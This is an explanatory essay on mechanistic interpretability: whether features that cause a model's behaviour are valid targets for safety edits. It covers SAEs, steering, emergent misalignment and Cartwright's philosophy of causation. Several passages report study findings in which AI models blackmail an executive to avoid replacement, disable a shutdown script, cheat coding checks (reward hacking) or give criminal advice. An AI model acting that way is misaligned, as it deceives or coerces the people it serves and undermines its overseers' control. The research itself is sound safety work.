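# Whether Features That Cause a Model's Behaviour Are Valid Targets for Safety Interventions

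## What a feature is, how its causal role is tested and how it is changed

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what text is likely to follow. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside such a network while it runs to work out what they represent. They have found patterns in those numbers, called features, that track things as different as a famous bridge, a bug in a program and the refusal of a request. Changing a feature can change what the model writes, so it might be possible to make models safer by finding the feature behind an unwanted behaviour and suppressing it, editing it out or training it away.

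Researchers disagree about how far evidence that a feature causes a behaviour justifies targeting that feature in a safety intervention. A feature is *causally implicated* in a behaviour when some intervention on it has changed the behaviour under tested conditions. It is a *valid target* when some available intervention on it is effective and specific enough for a stated purpose. An intervention is *effective* to the extent that it achieves its purpose in actual use, and *specific* to the extent that it changes only the behaviour the developer wants to change. A feature can be causally implicated without being a valid target, and researchers disagree mainly about how often that happens and what developers should do about it.

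### Activations and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool that lets non-experts run interpretability experiments, gives the example of "Colosseum", which one version of Meta's Llama model splits into four tokens. A model then turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation.

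Each layer computes something and adds the result to this vector. The running total at a token position is called the residual stream, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares to a shared memory. Two kinds of component add to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier token positions, and multilayer perceptrons, whose units are the model's neurons, transform the information already at a position. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

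This layout makes intervention possible. Later layers work only from the residual stream, so a researcher who changes it at a middle layer changes everything computed from it afterwards. The layout also limits what a single edit can do, because a later layer may add back what the researcher removed.

### Directions, neurons and learned features

An activation holds many pieces of information at once. The usual working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. If h is the activation and u is a vector of length 1 pointing in that direction, the dot product h·u measures how strongly the concept is present. For example, if h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), then h·u = 3, and the 4 reflects other information. A simple way to find a concept's direction is to take the average activation over texts that show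 a trait and subtract the average over texts that lack it.

Single neurons would be the most convenient features, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The superposition hypothesis proposes that this happens because networks represent more features than they have neurons, using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more such directions than it has dimensions. However, adding an amount a of one direction v changes the reading along another direction u by a·(v·u), which is small for any one pair but seldom exactly zero.

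A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to pull the overlapping features apart. Its encoder assigns a value to each feature in a large learned set:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Its decoder then rebuilds the activation x as a weighted sum of feature directions dᵢ:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ

Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the feature values, and the penalty drives most of those values to zero on any given token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. For 82% of the features sampled from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most of these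 features were not just copies of single neurons. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The part an SAE fails to capture is its reconstruction error, which here was up to 35% of the variance.

To label a feature, researchers usually look at the texts on which it is most active. One feature in the set of 34 million features was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and also in images. Such a label describes what activates the feature but doesn't show whether the feature affects the model's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues warn that a feature could respond consistently to something and still have no function. On two example prompts, they measured how active each feature was and how much the output changed when they removed it. The correlation between the two was only 0.12.

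### Changing a feature while the model runs

In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

h' = h + a·v

Here v is the direction and a is the strength. A negative value of a pushes h in the opposite direction. The push does not depend on the earlier value of h.

Ablation removes the feature's contribution, so the size of the change depends on how much was there. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), a paper on how a model's answers affect its later ones, uses this formula for a direction u of length 1:

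h' = h − ((h·u) − m)·u

The outer bracket is the difference between the current reading and a reference value m, and the formula subtracts that multiple of u. Setting m = 0 makes the reading zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average over a dataset slightly more principled, since an activation of zero isn't special. Resample ablation, another common variant, takes the value from a run on a different input.

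The choice can matter a good deal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these variants on one scale, using pairs of statements, one true and one false. A component's normal reading on the statement in hand is +1, its reading on the opposite statement is −1, and the midpoint, where the component does not distinguish the two, is 0. Suppose a component reads 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 3 and one unit of dose is 1, so setting the component to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −3. An intervention meant to remove a signal has instead pushed the component far past its normal reading for the false statement.

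Clamping holds a feature at a chosen value c. For an SAE feature, Templeton and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the encoder on the activation x to get the feature values.
2. Decode them and note the reconstruction error, x − x̂.
3. Set the chosen feature to c and leave the others as they are.
4. Decode the clamped features, then add back the reconstruction error.
5. Let the later layers run on the result.

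Since the decoder only takes a weighted sum, everything apart from the chosen feature cancels, and the procedure comes to

x' = x + (c − fᵢ(x))·dᵢ

Clamping is therefore steering with a strength that depends on the feature's current value, and clamping to zero ablates the feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives a formula for its own version in which the decoded features go straight to the next layer, so the intervention also discards the error term, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture.

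Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp a feature outside its observed range to get interesting results, and they typically tried values between −10 and 10 times its observed maximum. At 10 times its maximum, the Golden Gate Bridge feature led Claude to describe itself as the bridge. When they clamped a feature for errors in code to −5 times its maximum, the model predicted the output that a buggy program would have produced without the bug. At around 100 times the maximum, models typically produce nonsense, such as one token repeated. These effects are causal, but the experiments produced them in states the model may never enter in normal use.

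Activation patching replaces part of the model's internal state with a value from another run. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris", and the researcher saves the activations. The model then processes "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome". Finally, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher substitutes the activation from the Eiffel Tower run at one layer and one token position. If the prediction moves towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the Eiffel Tower answer in the Colosseum prompt. If nothing changes, the relevant information was somewhere else. In practice, researchers repeat this over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts to find the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, which is called localisation.

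Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying an activation from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two tests give different results when either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour. If component C is on whenever A or B is on, corrupting A alone changes nothing because B keeps C on, and a researcher who ran only that test would conclude that A plays no part. Real models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which other components made up for about 70% of what the ablated component had contributed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that at least some apparent repair comes from components that were already opposing the ablated one, and whose opposition ends when it is removed.

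A patching result also holds only for the kind of prompts in the experiment. Swapping the Louvre for the Colosseum identifies the components that handle the landmark. It gives no information about components that do the same thing in both cases, such as those that detect that the sentence is in English.

### Run-time edits, weight edits and further training

All of these interventions alter the model's activity during a run without changing the model itself. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, describe steering as a local and reversible change that doesn't update the model's parameters. When the developer switches the intervention off, the model behaves as it did before.

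A developer can instead edit the weights, the stored numbers with which each layer computes. If W is a matrix that writes into the residual stream, replacing it with W − u·uᵀ·W removes everything W would have written along the direction u. If the developer does this to every such matrix and to any constant terms, the model can no longer write along u. The edit is saved in the model file, so it applies for anyone who runs the model.

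Further training, or fine-tuning, also changes the weights, but the developer specifies examples and an objective, and an optimiser computes the changes. The objective may include a penalty on a feature, but even then the developer does not choose which weights change.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) brings these methods under one formula. If a layer normally computes Wh + b, the altered layer computes

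(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

where m₁ and m₂ set the size of the two changes. Steering alters only b, since adding a·v to a layer's output is the same as adding it to the constant term. Fine-tuning the layer's weights alters W as well, and the effect of a change in W depends on the input. A steering vector of fixed strength cannot do that at the point where it enters. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) establishes an equivalence between weight updates and changes to activations, but one that holds only locally and to first order and may break when the changes are large. A successful run-time test on a feature is some evidence about what a small weight change in the same place would do. It is much weaker evidence about a long training run.

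### Four claims that are easy to run together

A statement such as "this feature drives refusal" can carry any of four claims:

1. The feature predicts the behaviour.
2. Changing the feature changes the behaviour.
3. A given intervention on the feature achieves a stated safety purpose.
4. That intervention spares everything else.

Researchers usually test prediction with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Sawant and Krejčí point out that a probe can detect information in a model without showing how the model uses it. To learn what changing a feature does, researchers need an experiment. The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes this step from prediction to change as climbing a rung on the "ladder of causation".

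Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes from its interpretability team, describes two features that look alike but have different effects. Both are active when a model answers the question of what colour grass is, both are most active on text about green, and both directly promote green-related words. Inhibiting the first changes the answer from green to red, while inhibiting the second has no effect. The team traced the features that each one feeds into and found that the second leads to features concerned with the numerical codes for colours on web pages. When they asked the model for the code for green and inhibited the second feature, it gave the code for blue. The second feature therefore affects the model's behaviour, though not its answer about grass, so a description of a feature as "causal" is incomplete unless it names the behaviour and the prompts.

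Arad and colleagues found a similar split across thousands of features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Some features mainly track what is in the input text, others mainly influence the model's output, and few score highly on both.

An effect on the behaviour may also have little to do with the concept on the feature's label. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) holds that "significant ≠ variable-specific", because correlated nuisance factors can also produce a statistically clear effect. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered Alibaba's Qwen3-4B along an SAE feature for refusal and tested the model on XSTest, a set of dangerous prompts and harmless ones that look dangerous. The model refused 68.5% of the unsafe prompts without steering and 95.0% when steered with the refusal feature. Steering with a random feature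 also had a large effect, reducing refusals of unsafe prompts to 2.3%. If the test were only whether steering changes refusal, the random feature would pass it too. The refusal feature differs because it increases refusals, in line with its label.

The same experiment shows that whether a feature is a valid target depends on the purpose of the intervention as well as on the feature. Turning up the refusal feature raised refusals of the safe prompts from 3.2% to 51.6%, by a crude measure that counted any reply containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry". A developer who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones would call this effective but not at all specific, because it also made the model refuse harmless requests. However, He and colleagues had set out to make the model refuse whatever the user asked, and for that purpose the refusals of harmless prompts count as successes.

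In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that safety evaluations should report these matters separately. They treat finding a feature as a precondition for intervening, not as evidence that the feature is a valid means of control. They studied harm that arises from the combination of an image and a text, and measured how strongly a classifier detected it in a model's SAE features. In LlavaGuard, a safety model, editing one highly ranked feature suppressed this signal but also ruined the readings on harmless inputs. Editing other features, which the team chose by testing the effects of edits, suppressed the signal without disturbing the readings on harmless inputs. The team found no such selective edit in the general-purpose model Qwen3.5. Editing the top one or two features barely changed the signal, and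 editing broader directions suppressed it only by ruining the readings on harmless inputs too. Because the signal is a classifier's reading and not the text a model writes, suppressing it does not by itself achieve a safety purpose, even in LlavaGuard, where the generated text improved only modestly.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a model has two features, f1 and f2. An unwanted behaviour occurs whenever f1 + f2 is at least 1, and the model's score on a useful skill is 10·f1. A developer collects 100 inputs that all produce the behaviour. On 60 of them, f1 = 1 and f2 = 0. On the other 40, both features equal 1.

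The developer ablates f1 by setting it to zero. On the 60 inputs the sum falls from 1 to 0 and the behaviour stops. On the 40 it falls from 2 to 1, which is still enough to cause the behaviour. The number of inputs that produce the behaviour falls from 100 to 40, and the skill drops from 10 to 0 on every one of them.

Feature f1 passes the causal test by any ordinary standard, since ablating it stopped the behaviour on 60 of 100 inputs. As a safety measure, the ablation is only partly effective, and it is not specific because it destroys the skill. The 60% also depends on the sample. If both features were active on 95 of 100 inputs in actual use, the same ablation would leave the behaviour in place on those 95.

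Other interventions on the same two features give quite different results:

| Intervention | Inputs still showing the behaviour | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| Ablate f1 | 40 | 0 |
| Ablate f2 | 100 | 10 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 |
| Clamp f1 at 0.9 | 40 | 9 |
| Clamp f1 at 0.9 and ablate f2 | 0 | 9 |

Ablating f2 alone changes nothing, because f1 is active on every input in the sample. But f2 is not harmless, since f2 = 1 is enough to produce the behaviour on an input where f1 is absent. Clamping f1 at 0.9 stops the behaviour on the same 60 inputs as fully ablating it, but lowers skill by one point instead of ten. Ablating f2 as well stops the behaviour on the remaining 40, because the sum is then 0.9 on every input.

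The causal structure is the same in every row. The last intervention makes f1 and f2 valid targets when changed together, for a developer who can accept a small loss of skill, although ablating f1 alone looked like a poor trade-off. A developer who had seen only that result could not have known that the better intervention existed.

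## The case for targeting features that have been shown to cause a behaviour

In the invented example, the edit that worked best acted on f1 and f2, which both caused the behaviour. Editing a feature that only accompanied the behaviour would not have changed it. Researchers who see causal evidence as good grounds for targeting a feature start from this point. They accept that a first edit may be a bad one, as ablating f1 alone was, but they expect to fix the problem with a better edit to a cause.

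### Causes as handles

This view rests on the manipulability theory of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, such theories hold that if C really causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E. The philosopher James Woodward developed an influential version called interventionism.

A barometer reading is the standard example of something that predicts an event without causing it. A low reading predicts a storm because low air pressure produces both, but moving the needle by hand doesn't affect the weather. In Judea Pearl's notation, do(reading = low) means that somebody set the reading to low instead of observing it. P(storm | reading = low) is higher than P(storm), but P(storm | do(reading = low)) equals P(storm).

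On this account, calling a feature a cause of refusals means that some intervention on it would change refusals. A causal finding therefore already describes a way to change the behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the related argument that mechanistic explanations reveal opportunities for control that purely descriptive ones do not.

An edit to a feature counts as an intervention in Woodward's sense if, roughly, it alone fixes the feature's value, it affects the behaviour only through the feature, it doesn't depend on something else that affects the behaviour, and it leaves the behaviour's other causes as they were. Clamping meets the first condition because it overrides whatever the earlier layers computed, whereas steering only shifts the value. The second condition is harder to meet. A strong push along one direction may change a model's behaviour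 by disturbing other features that overlap with that direction, much as patients who take a useless drug may recover because of a placebo effect. Researchers therefore compare the result with pushes along random directions.

The argument is strongest for neural networks. In other fields, people often know a cause long before they can act on it, and sometimes they never can. The moon's gravity causes the tides, for example, but nobody can reduce it. In a language model, a developer with access to the internals can keep in place the same edit that revealed the cause. If subtracting a direction reduced a behaviour in an experiment, the developer already has a prototype of the safety measure, though an experiment that only induced the behaviour doesn't provide one.

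### From a cause to a target

Even so, several steps lie between "this feature causes the behaviour" and "suppress this feature":

1. *Lowering the feature reduces the behaviour.* This is an empirical assumption whenever the experiment only raised the feature. Interventionism requires that some change in the feature changes the behaviour, not that every change does.
2. *The behaviour depends on this feature when it arises in actual use.* This is also empirical. Geneticists know of genes that become active only when another gene fails, so that disabling the first leaves the trait in place, and language models contain backups too.
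3. *The effect carries over from the test to actual use.* This is empirical as well. One interventionist definition of a causal effect is the difference between the outcome when X is set to x and the outcome when X is set to x′, in background circumstances B. If B changes, the effect may change.
4. *The edit spares what the developer wants to keep.* This is empirical, and Woodward's conditions don't help with it. They rule out edits that reach the behaviour by some other route, but they put no limit on what else the feature causes. A perfect intervention on a feature with twenty effects will change all twenty.
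5. *The benefit is worth the cost.* This is a judgement about purposes, which the developer has to make after measuring both.

Supporters claim that the empirical assumptions hold often enough to make a feature shown to cause a behaviour the best place to start. They don't have to claim that a causal finding guarantees any of these assumptions. Their best evidence comes from work on two groups of features.

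### Persona features and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with insecure code and with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

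To find out what had changed inside the model, the team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers, and selected the 1,000 features whose average activation was most increased in the misaligned model. They then steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that most strongly produced misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

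Adding any of the ten directions made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the models trained on bad data. The second result is more important for safety because that misalignment came from training, so the features mattered even when nobody had artificially raised them.

The strongest of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Six of the other nine relate to sarcasm, some only loosely. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice amplifies the ones who would give such advice. Since those characters also do other bad things, the model becomes misaligned more broadly.

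None of the misaligned models had a pattern of misbehaviour that matched the effects of any one feature. Steering with the toxic persona feature led the model to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, while steering with the sarcasm and satire feature could produce factual errors. A developer who suppressed only the toxic persona feature might therefore leave some of the misbehaviour in place.

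Brief retraining also reduced misalignment. The team took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, because of a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced the score to 0.5%, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps.

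The retraining result gives supporters only limited help. It shows that the misalignment was shallow, which fits the idea that training had amplified a character the model had already learned. But the developer needs only ordinary good examples to do this retraining and doesn't have to know which feature was responsible, so for this behaviour it is an easy and effective alternative to targeting the feature.

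*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the feature experiments in four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes due only to the subject. The most striking result came from Gemma 3 27B, where steering with a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of answers misaligned. Training on bad advice made at most 35% of answers misaligned in any of the models.

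Vetter and colleagues also tested whether any push of this kind would do the same. In three of the models, they compared the features they had selected with 50 random ones from the same pool of features whose activity had risen most:

| Model | Average misalignment, selected features | Average misalignment, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
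| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

These are averages of each feature's best result with at most 10% of answers incoherent. They are low because most of the selected features had little effect, and only 20% of the candidates induced misalignment at all. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that steering in general caused the strong effects. This is better evidence than the refusal experiment on Qwen3-4B, where a random feature also had a large effect.

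Suppression worked in some cases. Subtracting one feature from Gemma 2 reduced misalignment from between 17% and 28% to about 1% in all three fields. However, the features that induced the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to suppress it across the three fields, so a feature that produces a behaviour when raised does not always remove it when lowered. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when the feature induces misalignment by the same mechanism that causes it in the model. Similarly, in the invented example, ablating f1 did not stop the behaviour on inputs where f2 was enough to cause it.

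Researchers find these features in models that are already misaligned, so the features might reflect the misalignment without having helped to cause it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this concern by extracting persona directions before any misaligned training, then testing them against an equal number of random directions. If training on bad data uses directions that already exist, developers could look for them in advance.

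### Emotion directions, blackmail and reward hacking

The second body of evidence comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026). The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories in which characters experience each of 171 emotions. They ran the stories through the model and extracted a direction for each emotion from the model's activations. The directions respond to more than emotional vocabulary. When the researchers increased only the dose in a user's message about having taken Tylenol, activity along the "afraid" direction rose as the dose became dangerous, and activity along the "calm" direction fell.

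In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it with another AI system, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios. Steering towards "desperate" or reducing "nervous" raised that rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it.

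A moderate amount of "angry" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its own leverage. A developer who measured only the blackmail rate might mistake strong anger for an improvement on moderate anger, even though the model had done a different kind of harm.

A second test used programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly but could pass by cheating the checks, which researchers call reward hacking. Raising "desperate" again increased the cheating, and raising "calm" reduced it. When the researchers lowered "calm", the cheating came with outbursts in capital letters. Raising "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning looked composed and methodical.

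Anthropic concludes from this that strengthening the representation of calm might reduce cheating, and so might teaching a model not to associate failed software tests with desperation. It also warns that training a model to suppress emotional expression may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to conceal them. That warning is about suppressing what the model writes, so if anything it favours editing the representations themselves.

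The results don't support a general rule that pleasant emotions make a model safer. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, cites experiments on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions and steering towards negative ones reduced them. Peiris suggests that the emotion directions may be proxies for the model's representation of its situation, such as having few options left. If so, the steering effects would still be real, but the same edit could fail wherever the emotion doesn't match the situation.

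### Why causes, and why inside the model

The persona experiments show the risk of targeting features that merely correlate with a behaviour. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature's activity rose after bad training and how well steering with it worked. A developer who suppressed the features that had risen most would mostly be editing features for things like prompt structure, and might harm the model's other abilities. In *Many Are My Names*, a study of how models represent the characters they play, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) therefore labelled each feature by what changed when they steered with it.

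Features that correlate with a behaviour are still useful for monitoring it, even if they don't cause it. In the OpenAI experiments, activity in the toxic persona feature rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. A developer could use that rise as a warning without editing the feature.

Supporters also prefer changing a model's internals to using output filters, which check what the model has written and block some of it. A filter that looked for signs of agitation would have missed the cheating that the model did in a calm tone, though one that examined the code might have caught it. Internal changes can also affect a wider range of behaviour. A developer has to decide what a filter should look for, whereas a direction such as "desperate" affects both blackmail and cheating, and may affect behaviour that nobody has thought to list. However,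 changing such a direction may also affect behaviour the developer wants to keep, such as a sympathetic reply to a desperate user.

### What supporters concede

Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward. They knew which behaviour to look for, a grader could detect it easily, and they had prompts that elicited it. The training that caused it was also brief and narrow, so the responsible features were likely to be among those that changed most. A developer looking for an unknown problem after months of varied training would have none of these advantages.

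The researchers studied detecting misalignment, checking training data for bad examples, and retraining on good ones as remedies. They used steering to establish what the features do, and did not propose leaving it on in a deployed model. Supporters who want to go further, by suppressing a feature permanently or by acting on it during training as work on persona vectors does, need evidence beyond the steering experiments.

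Causal evidence also does not always identify the best place to edit. The best-known reason for doubt is research on ROME, a method for changing facts stored in a model's weights. A developer may also have to choose between several similar "desperation" features. Causal testing does at least make the search manageable. It narrowed the OpenAI team's candidates from 1,000 to ten, few enough for a developer to check one by one for side effects.

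## The case for testing the intervention separately from the cause

Checking ten candidate features for side effects is a different task from finding out that they cause misalignment. Some philosophers and interpretability researchers think this difference matters a great deal, because a developer needs separate evidence for what causes a behaviour and for what to do about it. This view owes much to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who at first defended nearly the opposite.

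### Why strategies need causes

Cartwright (1979) begins *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* with a letter from TIAA, an American insurer of college teachers, trying to sell her life insurance. TIAA's customers lived longer on average than the customers of ordinary insurers, but TIAA admitted in the letter that buying a policy would not make her live longer. Giving up smoking does lengthen lives. Cartwright argues that only causal laws can account for this difference between buying a policy and giving up smoking, because correlations don't separate effective strategies from useless ones.

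Her main example is a population in which smokers happen to exercise a lot. With invented numbers, the cases of heart disease might look like this:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| People who exercise | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| People who do not | 10 of 20 (50%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Everyone | 18 of 100 (18%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

Smokers have less heart disease overall, although smoking raises the risk both for people who exercise and for people who don't. To avoid such reversals, Cartwright compares people only within groups that are causally homogeneous, meaning that everyone in the group is alike in all the other causes of the effect. If K stands for one arrangement of those other causes, then C causes E if and only if

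P(E | C & K) > P(E | K)

for every possible K, setting aside factors that C itself brings about. A strategy S is effective for a goal G if it raises the probability of G on average over the situations the person might be in:

Σ P(G | S & K)·P(K) > Σ P(G | K)·P(K)

In the table, half of the 200 people exercise. If they all smoked and kept their exercise habits, 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30% of them would get heart disease, compared with 25.5% now. Smoking therefore does not protect the heart, although it appears to in the bottom row of the table.

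The calculation goes wrong if K contains the wrong factors. The graduate school at Berkeley was once accused of discriminating against women because it admitted them at a lower rate than men. Within most of its 85 departments the rates were about equal, and the overall gap arose because women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. Cartwright points out that this explanation clears the school only because the choice of department affects an applicant's chances of admission. If the gap had disappeared when applicants were sorted by roller-skating skill, nobody would have accepted that as a defence. People therefore need to know some causes already to choose which factors to hold fixed.

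In 1979, Cartwright also thought that introducing a cause of G is an effective strategy for bringing about G in any situation. This would support targeting features that cause a behaviour. But her standard for a cause is much stricter than the one for calling a feature causally implicated. She requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every causally homogeneous situation, not just in one experiment.

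### Why causes are not enough

Thirty years later, Cartwright withdrew the argument. Cartwright (2009), in *How To Do Things With Causes*, still holds that her formula is a good test for causes, but no longer thinks that it shows what will happen when somebody acts on one. A test for whether A causes R changes A and leaves the rest of situation K alone. People who introduce A in practice usually change other things that affect R, which puts them in a new situation, L, and the probabilities may change as well. What they need to know is whether

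P′(R | A & L) > P(R | not-A & K)

where P′ stands for the new probabilities.

California's programme to reduce class sizes shows how intervening on a cause can go wrong. Smaller classes can help children learn to read, but the state halved class sizes everywhere within a short time, so it needed twice as many teachers and classrooms and could not find enough good ones. Poor teaching and facilities offset the benefit of smaller classes, and reading scores did not rise as hoped.

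The causal relation may also hold only in certain settings. Pressing a lever in a car makes the car speed up, but pressing a similar lever on a toaster makes toast. Cartwright calls the arrangement that makes such a relation hold a "nomological machine", and acting on the relation can damage it. The economist Robert Lucas argued that governments often do this, because people respond to a new policy by changing the behaviour it relied on.

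Cartwright even came to think that a good strategy need not act on a cause. When her husband, the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, was retiring from Oxford and had a job offer from Stanford, she worried that he might not really want to move. He assured her that he would live longer if he bought TIAA insurance. She thinks he was right because, although the policy itself would do nothing for his health, he would have to become a professor in California to buy it.

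In *Hunting Causes and Using Them*, Cartwright and Efstathiou identify two problems that separate finding a cause from using it. The conditions that support a causal relation may change over time, and a result from one setting may not carry over to another. An experiment that removes every disturbing factor and then shows that C causes E does not establish what C will do when those factors return. In their example, a magnet will certainly attract an earring stuck between floorboards, but may not get it out.

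A language model is an easier case than a school system, because steering acts on the same model in the experiment and in use. But the inputs will differ. OpenAI's persona experiments used 44 prompts to select features, whereas a deployed model receives prompts nobody anticipated. Some users will also look for wordings that get past the edit, much as people adapt to a policy in Lucas's argument. Fine-tuning is closer to the California case, because it changes many things at once and may alter what the feature does.

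### Stable and specific causes

Interventionism can accommodate much of this, because James Woodward doesn't treat all causes as equally useful. In *Causation in Biology*, Woodward (2009) describes several ways causal relationships differ. One is stability, or whether the relationship still holds when background conditions change. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, a post on a philosophy blog, gives the example of a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin. Skin colour affects literacy there, but would not in a society that taught everyone.

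Woodward connects specificity with two ideas. The first is fine control, in which many different settings of a cause produce correspondingly different effects, as with a dimmer but not an on-off switch. The second is the ideal of one cause with one effect. This is close to the specificity of an intervention, but Woodward is describing how a cause relates to its effects. A developer can often choose a gentler way of changing the same cause. In the invented example, the model lost far less skill when f1 was clamped than when it was ablated, although f1 had the same effects in both cases.

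Woodward also asks whether the description of a cause has the right level of detail, a property he calls proportionality. Suppose a model writes insults in every language and a researcher finds a feature for French insults. Suppressing it might well reduce insults in French, but the description "a feature that causes insults" would lead a developer to expect fewer insults in every language.

A single successful steering experiment doesn't measure how stable a feature's effect is or how many other effects the feature has.

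### Measured success on a task

Some interpretability researchers have reached a similar position without relying on the philosophy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, explains why the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a safety goal, which it calls a North Star, and picks a "proxy task" that it can measure on current models. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal. For example, if the goal is to stop models from acting differently during tests, the task might be to suppress that behaviour in a model that already shows it.

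The team learned this partly from its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It had judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features, and improved that score without finding out what the improvement was useful for. Tests on actual tasks were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on SAE features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. SAEs also worked poorly for making models forget things, though they were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

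If a developer wants to stop a behaviour, the relevant measurement is whether it stops, and the method that performs best may not involve a feature at all. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and was told it would be shut down before it could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. A search for a "self-preservation feature" might have found something that affected the behaviour, but a clearer prompt was enough to stop it.

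Measured success can also mislead, because a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable reply, sees this as the main risk in the programme. Yogesh's more hostile *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* tells researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

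Cartwright's later work partly supports these critics. A proxy task is a test in one setting, so good results on it, like a causal finding, may not carry over to other settings. She objects when governments respond to this problem with more trials, and advises them to work out what arrangement makes a programme succeed. So researchers may agree that a causal finding is not enough but disagree about what to add. For a run-time edit to a language model, measurement looks like the better first step, because developers can easily try the edit on thousands of varied prompts, and nobody yet understands these models well enough to predict the results. Understanding matters more when the important cases are rare or unsafe to test.

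### Reporting where control fails

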